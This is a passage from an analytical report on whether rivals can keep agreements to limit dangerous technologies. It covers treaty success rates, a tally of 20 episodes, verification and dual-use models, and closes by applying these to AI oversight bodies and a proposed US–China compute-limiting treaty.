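To find out what separated success from failure, Lippert used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that sorts cases by their combination of conditions and looks for combinations that usually lead to the same outcome. The four conditions were:

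- a rivalry between great powers
- limits on what a country could own anywhere, such as a cap on its battleships
- a demilitarised area
- "delegation", meaning that the parties gave an outside body authority to carry out the agreement

Great-power rivalry did not predict failure by itself. Agreements often failed when great powers limited their national forces without putting an outside body in charge or demilitarising an area, as in the London, Anglo-German, INF and CFE agreements. Agreements that gave an outside body strong authority and involved no great-power rivalry mostly did well, including those on Cyprus and Northern Ireland. Great powers also managed to keep soldiers out of particular places without an outside body.

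The 22 cases hardly test Lippert's suggestion that delegation may help great powers keep their agreements, though it is plausible. Only the settlements after the two world wars combined delegation, national limits and great-power rivalry. The victors imposed both settlements, and only one succeeded. The agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine shared the same four conditions, yet the first two held and the third collapsed. The study provides better evidence that great powers' limits on their own forces tend to fail than of how to prevent such failures.

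### Do treaties change what countries do?

A treaty can last for decades without changing anyone's behaviour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a 2022 review that they published with several colleagues, the first attempt to pool the evidence on whether treaties change behaviour. The reviewers collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties, converted the results of the 82 better ones to a common statistical scale, and combined them.

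Treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects of the kind intended, but treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and the sea did not. Poirier answered "Not really" to the title question of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body, was the one design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no visible difference. Treaties also seemed to have smaller effects when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because a text that everyone can accept has to be weak.

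These results are weaker evidence about arms races than they seem. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the ABM Treaty, SALT I and every other agreement between Washington and Moscow alone. A review may also find no effect because nobody has studied a treaty well. The effect of a worldwide ban is hard to measure because there is no similar world without the ban for comparison. An average can also hide a success. Environmental treaties as a group showed no effect, even though production of ozone-depleting chemicals almost ended under the Montreal Protocol.

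The finding on enforcement should be read with similar caution, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to obey. The review is still a good reason not to assume that a treaty worked because it lasted.

### Lists of technologies that people gave up

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for restraint outside treaties. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it might do to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists 11 plausible cases that the group has not yet examined, including airships and the genetic engineering of humans.

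Geoengineering, or artificially cooling the planet, is the most striking of the three. It might bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Yet climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. For years scientists hardly wrote about the subject. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

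AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its cases is whether anyone was really tempted to go ahead. Cooling the planet would be worth trillions to the world, but no company could collect the money. Faster vaccine trials would have saved many lives without necessarily earning the manufacturers much more. Rivals who expect a technology to bring them wealth or military power are more tempted. Most of the cases also involve regulators, ethics boards or voters stopping something in their own country, not rivals agreeing to stop together.

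Such a list cannot give a success rate, because it includes a technology only if somebody held back. Even if all 14 of AI Impacts' cases are genuine, the rate would be 70% if the world has faced 20 temptations of this kind and 1.4% if it has faced 1,000. Calculating it would also require a list of the technologies that people found tempting and built, which could be very long. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas's collection of historical examples of technological restraint has the same limitation. These collections can still disprove the claim that people always build whatever is profitable.

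### A tally of 20 episodes

The table below is this report's own count, and other people could reasonably code some rows differently. It covers 20 attempts by rivals to limit a technology together, including four that produced no agreement. It leaves out attempts whose outcome is still open, such as AI companies' pledges, talks between the United States and China, and warnings about mirror-image bacteria.

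| Episode | Acute race pressure? | Did the rivals agree? | Did the limits cover the leading edge? | Did they last ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on gas, 1899 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geneva Protocol on gas and germ weapons, 1925 | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Geneva naval conference, 1927 | Yes | No | No | No |
| London Naval Treaty, 1930 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
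| World Disarmament Conference, 1932–34 | No | No | No | No |
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nuclear testing moratorium, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Talks on multiple warheads (MIRVs), 1970–72 | Yes | No | No | No |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
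| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gene splicing, from 1974 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Nuclear operators' institute (INPO), 1979 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Responsible Care, from 1989 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
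| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Race pressure was the hardest column to fill in. The two attempts to limit cruisers, in 1927 and 1930, count as acute because the navies were watching one another's ship orders and could change the balance within a few years. The World Disarmament Conference does not, because Germany was still largely disarmed when it opened. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not either, because the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to improve their own bombs and did not want to spread them. The United States had closed its germ weapons programme before the treaty on those weapons, so only one side was still racing.

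The Hague declaration gets a "yes" for lasting because it held for about 15 years, even though it failed in the first general war.

A full success needs a clear yes to all three questions about the outcome. If "partly" counts as no, the rates are:

| Group | Episodes | Rivals agreed | They agreed and the limits lasted | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) |
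| Acute race pressure | 9 | 6 (67%) | 4 (44%) | 2 (22%) |
| No acute race pressure | 11 | 8 (73%) | 6 (55%) | 2 (18%) |
| Limits clearly covered the leading edge | 7 | 7 (100%) | 4 (57%) | 4 (57%) |

If "partly" counts as yes, the number of full successes rises from four to eight of the 20 cases, and from two to three of the nine cases under acute pressure.

The full successes are the Washington treaty, the ABM Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and INPO. Only the first two came during a race. The chemical arms race was over by the time the convention was signed in 1993, and nuclear operators had never really raced each other, so the convention and INPO are weak evidence about what racing rivals can do.

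Rivals under acute pressure failed about equally often at each of three stages: reaching an agreement, covering the leading edge of the technology, and making the agreement last ten years. Six of the nine attempts produced an agreement. Two of those six, the Partial Test Ban and SALT I, left out at least part of the leading edge. The other four covered it, but two of them collapsed within ten years.

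The starting estimate of success is about 22% (two of nine) when there is only a proposal during an acute race, 33% (two of six) when there is an agreement, and 50% (two of four) when that agreement clearly covers the leading edge of the technology. The estimate must be lower for a race in which nobody has yet proposed a limit, but it can't be calculated because nobody has a list of such races. It would be much lower if Coe and Vaynman are right that arms control is rare.

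Surprisingly, attempts did about as well under acute pressure as without it. Governments in a hard race may negotiate only when they see some chance of success. Another possible reason is that several of the attempts made without such pressure, such as the Hague declaration and Responsible Care, did not involve leading-edge technology. The similarity may also be due to chance, because with groups of only nine and 11 attempts, a large real difference could easily fail to show up.

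The tally's overall success rate of 20% is far below the 60% in Kreps's list and the 59% in Lippert's. Most of the gap comes from the tally's requirement that controls cover the leading edge of the technology. Without that requirement, ten of the 20 episodes (50%) would count as successes. Lippert's list also includes only agreements that countries reached. Of the 14 clear agreements in the tally, ten (71%) lasted ten years, compared with 23% of the international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied.

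### How much can two successes in nine show?

Two successes in nine is a rate of 22%, but the true chance of success could be quite different, because even a fair coin sometimes lands heads only twice in nine throws. A simple Bayesian calculation shows how wide the range is. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then gives more weight to the rates that make the actual record more probable.

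If the true rate is *p*, the probability of exactly two successes in nine attempts is 36*p*²(1 − *p*)⁷. The 36 is the number of ways to choose which two attempts succeed. Four possible rates give these results:

| If the true success rate were | The chance of exactly two successes in nine would be |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 22% | 31% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 80% | 0.03% |

A rate of 50% is therefore possible but fits the record much worse than 22% does, and a rate of 80% hardly fits. The average of all possible rates, weighted in this way, is (2 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2), or 27%. It is a little above 22% because the calculation initially treated all rates as equally likely, which put the average at 50% before any cases were counted. Ninety per cent of the weight lies between 9% and 51%.

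That range is wide but still too narrow. The formula accounts for the small number of episodes, but it is valid only if the episodes are independent, the list is a fair sample and every row is coded correctly, and none of these conditions holds.

Six of the nine episodes involve the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other three involve the same three navies within a decade. The ABM Treaty, SALT I and the failed talks on multiple warheads all came out of a single negotiation, and if relations had been worse in 1972, all three might have failed. The nine episodes are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate rivalries would be. If they are worth only four independent cases, one of them a success, the 90% range for the success rate runs from 8% to 66%.

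The list also favours famous episodes and has no US–Soviet talks that began after 1972. The INF Treaty of 1987 would probably count as a success, since it abolished a whole class of new missiles and both sides kept to it for well over ten years. But the two governments failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, and their talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in the late 1970s and again in the 1980s. Adding one success and two failures would make the record three in 12, or 25%, so these particular omissions make little difference.

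Attempts that left no record are more worrying, because nearly all of them must have failed. A minister may suggest a limit, hear from the admirals that it is impossible and never mention it to the other side. Two companies may discuss a delay over dinner and drop it. If nine such failures were added to the nine episodes in the tally, the success rate would be two in 18, or 11%. Nobody knows the real number of failures, which also depends on how serious a proposal must be to count as an attempt.

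Coding is another source of error. In the article, Lippert treats the agreements on the Turkish straits in 1936, Northern Ireland in 1998 and Georgia in 2008 as creating demilitarised areas, but in the appendix Lippert says they did not.

### Changing two disputed rows

With only nine episodes, changing a single row moves the success rate by 11 percentage points. Two rows are especially open to argument.

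The first is SALT I, which is rated only "partly" for the leading edge because it did not limit multiple warheads. Someone who thinks the real race was the Soviet build-up of launchers would change that rating to "yes", making SALT I a full success.

The ABM Treaty might not count as a success, because missile defences were not really the leading edge if neither country valued them much.

Requiring limits to last longer would lower the success count more than either change. By Lippert's standard, the Washington treaty ended too soon, and the ABM Treaty would score 0.6 because the United States eventually withdrew. No case under acute pressure would then count as a full success.

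| Coding of the nine episodes under acute pressure | Full successes | Rate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the tally | 2 | 22% | 9–51% |
| SALT I covered the leading edge | 3 | 33% | 15–61% |
| The ABM Treaty did not | 1 | 11% | 4–39% |
| Both changes | 2 | 22% | 9–51% |
| Lippert's standard for how long an agreement must last | 0 | 0% | 1–26% |

Lippert's standard is probably too demanding for a fast race. A limit that lasted 13 years, as the Washington treaty did, would span several generations of many technologies. The two coding changes are harder to dismiss, and a reasonable person could make either one.

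A forecaster could therefore defend a starting estimate of about 10% to 35% for the chance that a new attempt under acute race pressure succeeds. An estimate of 70% would be much harder to defend, because if rivals succeeded that often, the chance of seeing two or fewer successes in nine attempts would be less than 1 in 200.

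## What the agreements that held had in common

In all four full successes in the tally, rivals could check on each other without giving away secrets they badly needed to keep. They could count battleships and missile-defence launchers from outside. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear operators' institute, INPO, used inspectors, but members could tolerate what the inspectors learned. Few arms races allow such checks, and several political scientists have tried to explain why.

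### When a deal needs inspectors

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals carry on an expensive arms race when both would gain by agreeing on its likely result and saving the money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a country can show that it is complying by letting its rival inspect.

The model has two countries, A and B, dividing something they both want. In each round, A offers B a share, and B decides whether to try to build a new weapon in secret. The attempt costs B *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A notices it with probability τ. The deal ends once A catches B or B's new weapon appears. Both sides value the next round δ times as much as the current one, where δ is a little below 1.

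Without inspectors, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding a race, which is also the largest reward A can give B for complying. *W* is what B would get with the new weapon, and *V* is what B would get in a race without it. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, since B forfeits the reward if the weapon works or if A notices the attempt. The right side is B's expected gain.

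Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disputed prize is worth 1 per round and δ is 0.9, so it is worth 10 over all future rounds. In a race A would get 5.2 and B would get 4, so *S* is 10 − 5.2 − 4, or 0.8. With the new weapon B would get 9. Arming costs 0.5 a round and has a 20% chance of success, so B's expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.2 × (9 − 4) − 0.5, or 0.4. B's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 0.8, which equals 0.4 when τ, the share of attempts A catches, is about 44%. If A's spies and satellites would catch half of all attempts, the two countries need no inspectors. If they would catch only 30%, B will cheat, so A will not make the deal.

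Inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but the transparency–security trade-off creates a second requirement. A could exploit what the inspectors found, and B could expel them and start arming. If these two alternatives are together worth more than everything the countries have to share, no division will keep both of them in the deal. Writing *X* for what A would get in a race after inspecting B, the condition is

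1 + δ*X* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

With the same numbers this becomes 5 + 0.9*X* ≤ 10, so *X* can be at most about 5.56.

| How A watches B | Chance of catching an attempt | What A would get in a race | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good satellites, no inspectors | 50% | 5.2 | Yes |
| Poor satellites, no inspectors | 30% | 5.2 | No, B would cheat |
| Inspectors who learn little else | 80% | 5.4 | Yes |
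| Inspectors who learn a lot | 80% | 6.0 | No, A would exploit what it learned |

In the third row, B is slightly weaker than before, with 3.8 in a race, so it has more to gain from the weapon. A now needs about a 51% chance of catching an attempt, and inspectors still provide more than that. In the last row, B foresees what A would do and keeps the inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both countries can arm, but inspection then has to be safe for both.

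In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. A would know at once if B started and could respond as it would have without a deal, so A would lose nothing by trying one. This holds only if A can reward B enough for complying and B has no other use for what it gives up, but many technologies have other uses.

### Iraq, the years between the wars and the Cold War

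Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search the palaces where he lived and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

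Iraq is outside the tally because its disarmament was forced, but it clearly shows the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off. That is harder to accept, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and a government trying to remove Saddam might have refused any deal that kept him in power.

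Between the world wars, governments limited battleships but not armies or aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal its empty stores. American officials also worried that inspections would show Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman considered whether governments had chosen to limit offensive weapons rather than defensive ones. They found that delegates argued over which weapons were offensive, but they saw little sign that the distinction decided what governments limited.

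The Cold War talks on intermediate-range missiles provide a better test, because the proposed inspections changed while the weapon stayed the same. The missiles were carried on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. From 1980 to 1983 the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. Its officials gradually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a cereal factory.

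In the second round of talks, from 1985, American negotiators asked for permanent monitoring of only one missile factory. Engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate to measure the second stage of each departing missile. The scan could distinguish a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 but revealed little else. Soviet leaders had meanwhile begun to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation. In a 1986 debate about inspecting conventional forces, the head of the General Staff warned the Politburo that inspectors would "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. The two governments signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Better inspections clearly helped, but they may not fully explain the agreement, because Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds.

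Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The figure does not measure how much of that spending governments would have avoided if inspection had been safe.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off severe. They studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver weapons, and split some into periods, for a total of 29 cases. They rated each case on whether an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and whether the technology is confined to a few uses or spread through the armed forces and the economy.

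The answer to the first question determines how closely a rival needs to look, and the answer to the second determines how much else the rival will see. An inspector at a uranium plant learns little about a country's tanks, but an inspector at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products.

| | Few uses | Widespread |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970: best prospects | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: limits with satellites or restricted inspections |
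| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology: limits often need intrusive inspections | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention.

Space weapons became harder to limit by agreement as space technology developed. In 1967 governments agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Satellites then did only a few jobs, and American intelligence agencies were confident that they could recognise a bomb among them. By the late 1970s armed forces and many businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space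 Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections would reveal too much.

This theory explains the missile limits of 1972 differently from Coe and Vaynman, who credit satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the United States already had spy satellites in 1964, when talks on a missile freeze failed. At that time, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. Satellites also improved over those years, so it is hard to say which change mattered more, and negotiators probably needed both.

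Vaynman and Volpe rated the cases themselves, and other scholars might classify some differently. Their cases also include limits that victors imposed on defeated countries. Even so, the failures in the dead zone are striking because governments repeatedly tried to reach agreements there. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, since military and civilian systems may differ only in their code. Daley sees more hope for monitoring large training runs, which need conspicuous buildings and a lot of power, although the same chips may do both commercial and secret work.

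### Politics at home

Technology changes slowly, but governments sometimes sign agreements they rejected a few years earlier. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside one country often explains the change. A new leader or a wave of unrest makes rivals less sure what that country will do next. Vaynman thinks this uncertainty can lead to arms control as well as to conflict, which is what most scholars expect.

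Growing uncertainty about a rival can lead to an agreement by two routes. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat will not bother to negotiate. If a new leader takes over and that estimate falls to 50%, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with thorough inspections. Vaynman calls this "risking", and the INF Treaty is the main example. American officials disagreed about whether Gorbachev was sincere, while Soviet advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. In the other route, "hedging", two governments that trusted each other enough to rely on an informal understanding become less sure of each other and write it down, with light monitoring.

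Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. In a 2014 dissertation using data from 1816 to 2007, Vaynman found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes.

These results are about signing agreements, though, and upheaval can also end them. The struggle inside the Japanese navy after 1930 brought opponents of the naval limits to power. A change of government may be a good time to start talks, but an agreement meant to last ten years must survive several more such changes.

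### How treaty bodies check and punish

Wasil and colleagues compare how five arrangements for dangerous technologies are run. The five include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate their arms export controls.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who decides | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
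| IAEA | Its own inspectors | A 35-country board, with 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology | An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 |
| START treaties | Each side inspects the other | Both sides must agree | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Its own inspectors | A 41-country council, usually by a two-thirds vote | Syria kept using chemical weapons |
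| Wassenaar Arrangement | Nobody | All members must agree | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | Conferences of members | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme |

Members of an agreement need some reliable way to check that the others are complying, but they do not have to use inspectors. The Washington and ABM treaties lasted without any. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, but their five cases cannot prove this without a comparison group.

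The table gives better evidence about voting. If every member has to agree, a government that breaks the rules can block the response, as Russia has done. Majority voting avoids that problem, but neither the IAEA nor the chemical weapons body can punish a serious offender by itself. Each refers the case to the UN Security Council, where a great power can use its veto. This is a reason for caution about Lippert's suggestion that giving authority to an outside body may help great powers keep their agreements, because the outside bodies have had the least power over the members that most needed restraining.

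### Six conditions, tested against the cases

Seven agreements in the tally clearly covered the leading edge. They are the fairest test of what makes a demanding limit last.

| Agreement | Did it last ten years? | Could members check compliance? | Parties | Were the main rivals in an equal position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Yes | Yes, from outside | 5 | No, Japan accepted a lower limit |
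| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes, by satellite | 2 | Yes |
| INPO, 1979 | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | Every American operator | Roughly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Yes for declared stocks, with inspectors | 193 today | Roughly |
| Testing moratorium, 1958 | No | Only for larger explosions | 3 | No, the United States led |
| London, 1930 | No | Yes, from outside | 3 main naval powers | No, Japan again accepted less |
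| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | No | 187 today | No, the United States had already given up its weapons |

**Checkability** best separates the agreements that lasted from those that failed. Members could check compliance with all four that lasted, but with only one of the three that failed. The exception was the London treaty, which failed even though cruisers were about as easy to count as the battleships covered by the Washington treaty, which lasted. Japan escaped the London limits by giving notice and leaving, so it did not need to cheat. Checking therefore seems close to necessary for a demanding limit, but it cannot keep a member from leaving once it no longer wants the agreement.

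**How many parties own the technology** matters more than how many join the agreement. The ABM Treaty had only two parties, but the same two governments failed to limit multiple warheads in the same negotiation. The Montreal Protocol succeeded with every country in the United Nations. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and two countries held most of the world's chemical weapons, so the other members of those agreements had much less to give up.

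**Equality** between the parties was nearly as common as checkability. Rivals can agree on equal limits more easily when neither has to give up a lead, and the ABM Treaty is the clearest case. Vaynman and Volpe think parity may well be essential, and note that China seems unwilling to discuss arms control until it has caught up with the United States. The Washington treaty is the exception because it gave Japan a lower ratio, and resentment of that ratio later helped to destroy it.

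The Chemical Weapons Convention was easier because the parties placed little value on the weapons they gave up. The battleship agreement does not fit this pattern, since all three main navies still valued battleships highly. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that it is not enough for only one side to place little value on a weapon. The United States had little use for germ weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted them.

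A technology's civilian value can be as large an obstacle to an agreement as its military value. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars. Spies could then have checked for mechanised armies without inspectors, because every truck would have been a violation. No government would have given up civilian vehicles for this, and the model does not include losses of this kind.

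**A recent shock** helped produce the Partial Test Ban, signed nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. But the missile freeze failed in 1964, while the crisis was still recent, and the destruction of Hiroshima did not bring agreement on the atomic bomb in 1946. Negotiators in 1946 and 1964 had no form of inspection that both sides would accept, whereas those in 1963 could avoid the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. A shock seems to make leaders more willing to sign a deal that they already know how to check.

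**Penalties for outsiders** worked well in the Montreal Protocol, which cut off trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The ABM Treaty had no such penalties and needed none, because no third country could have upset the balance. Penalties matter most when outsiders can take the business that members give up, as new competitors did with many cartels. Penalties also have limits. Washington and Moscow pressed other countries hard to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and members can receive help with civilian nuclear energy, as Wasil and colleagues describe, but India, Pakistan and Israel still stayed out.

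### Did agreements hold only when nobody wanted the technology?

A sceptic could explain most of this record more simply by saying that governments keep limits on weapons they do not want. This fits the gas shells of 1899 and the American germ weapons well, and perhaps the chemical stockpiles.

The Washington treaty does not fit this pattern, because the United States scrapped partly built ships under it. The ABM Treaty is a less clear exception, but it kept restricting the United States after American interest in missile defence revived.

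A government may badly want a weapon if its rival has one and still prefer that neither side has it. The sceptic's argument confuses these two preferences. Under the INF Treaty, both sides gave up new missiles they had paid for and deployed, because each cared more about removing the other's missiles than keeping its own. Soviet leaders wanted to remove the American Pershing 2, which could reach Moscow with very little warning, and the Americans wanted to remove the SS-20s that threatened Western Europe.

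The sceptic is right about cases of Deadlock, such as Japan's naval policy by 1936. The Japanese admirals did not change their minds, even though compliance was easy to check, there were few parties and another treaty was on offer.

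## Whether an AI oversight body could hold together

Frontier AI companies could run an oversight body themselves, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do, or the United States and China could sign an agreement and send inspectors into each other's data centres. A company body could see much of its members' work but could not stop them from leaving. The United States and China could punish countries that stayed out of their agreement, but their inspectors would struggle to check research, which AI systems increasingly do themselves.

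### Two designs and six conditions

Neither design meets all the conditions that helped earlier agreements to last.

| Condition | Companies' standards body | US–China agreement with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Can members check compliance? | Largely, if evaluators work inside each company | Yes for chips and large training runs, poorly for research |
| Do only a few parties own the technology? | Yes, but some of them are outside the body | Yes, mainly two countries |
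| Are the main rivals in an equal position? | Roughly | No, the United States leads |
| Do they place little value on what they give up? | No | No |
| Has there been a recent shock? | Yes, the attack on Hugging Face | None that both governments have treated as a shared danger |
| Would outsiders pay a penalty? | No | Yes, if the two countries withhold chips |

Evaluators inside a company can inspect its code, training runs and unreleased models, but may not be free to share what they learn. For example, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report on its research. METR kept the right to say when this happened and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. A report with such gaps may be enough to support common safety rules, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up a lead.

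The companies' design is weakest on penalties. Nuclear operators stayed in INPO because their insurer and the government regulator would have made leaving expensive. An AI company that quit the planned body, or never joined, could still sell its models. Congress could make membership compulsory, as it did for stockbrokers, but that would not restrain what Chinese companies build in China.

Under a US–China agreement, the two governments could cut off chips to countries that refused to join. But holding both countries to the same ceiling would end the United States' lead, and in 1970 the White House was unwilling to give up a similar lead in multiple-warhead missiles.

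### What inspectors could count

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, have drafted a detailed US–China treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They think the halt might have to last for decades. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models.

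The draft limits the computing used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The limit is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer shows its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
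| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much computing.

Inspectors could enforce such a limit because large training runs need many specialised chips. Scher and colleagues measure the size of a cluster in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared, monitored building.

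| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the ceiling | How hard the cluster is to find | When governments should have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Harder | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Probably quite difficult | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot the largest sites by their heat, substations and transmission lines. For smaller ones, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with engineers and informants. The timetable looks optimistic, because the treaty text gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and start monitoring it, while the implementation plan allows two years for the smallest. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would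 be enough for ten hidden clusters that could each reach the ceiling in little more than a day.

New chips are easier to follow because few companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and two or three companies supply most of the memory the processors need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

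Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing there. Under 2025 methods, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so inspectors could fit network cables that were too slow for training but fast enough to run finished models. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. Monitoring through the chips themselves would require fewer visits, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

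### What inspectors would miss

Counting chips works only while powerful AI needs many of them. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year. If that continued for four years, a training run just below the ceiling could match one that takes 81 times as much computing today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh on its own.

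The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. The number of people to watch is manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach to AI, and such a group would be hard to find.

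Research by AI systems is even harder to police. Inspectors can tell when someone is training a new model much more easily than they can tell whether an existing model is serving customers or helping to design its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this problem mattered less because existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up research substantially.

That assumption is now out of date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. An agreement signed now would have to monitor what models do as well as how companies train them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more invasive, and it could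 also expose customers' data and trade secrets.

Limits on chips might still slow research done by AI, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the recent acceleration rules out the strongest claims about this bottleneck, since extra research labour did speed up progress. A shortage of chips for experiments could still become a serious constraint later. If it does, inspectors who count chips will also restrain research they cannot see.

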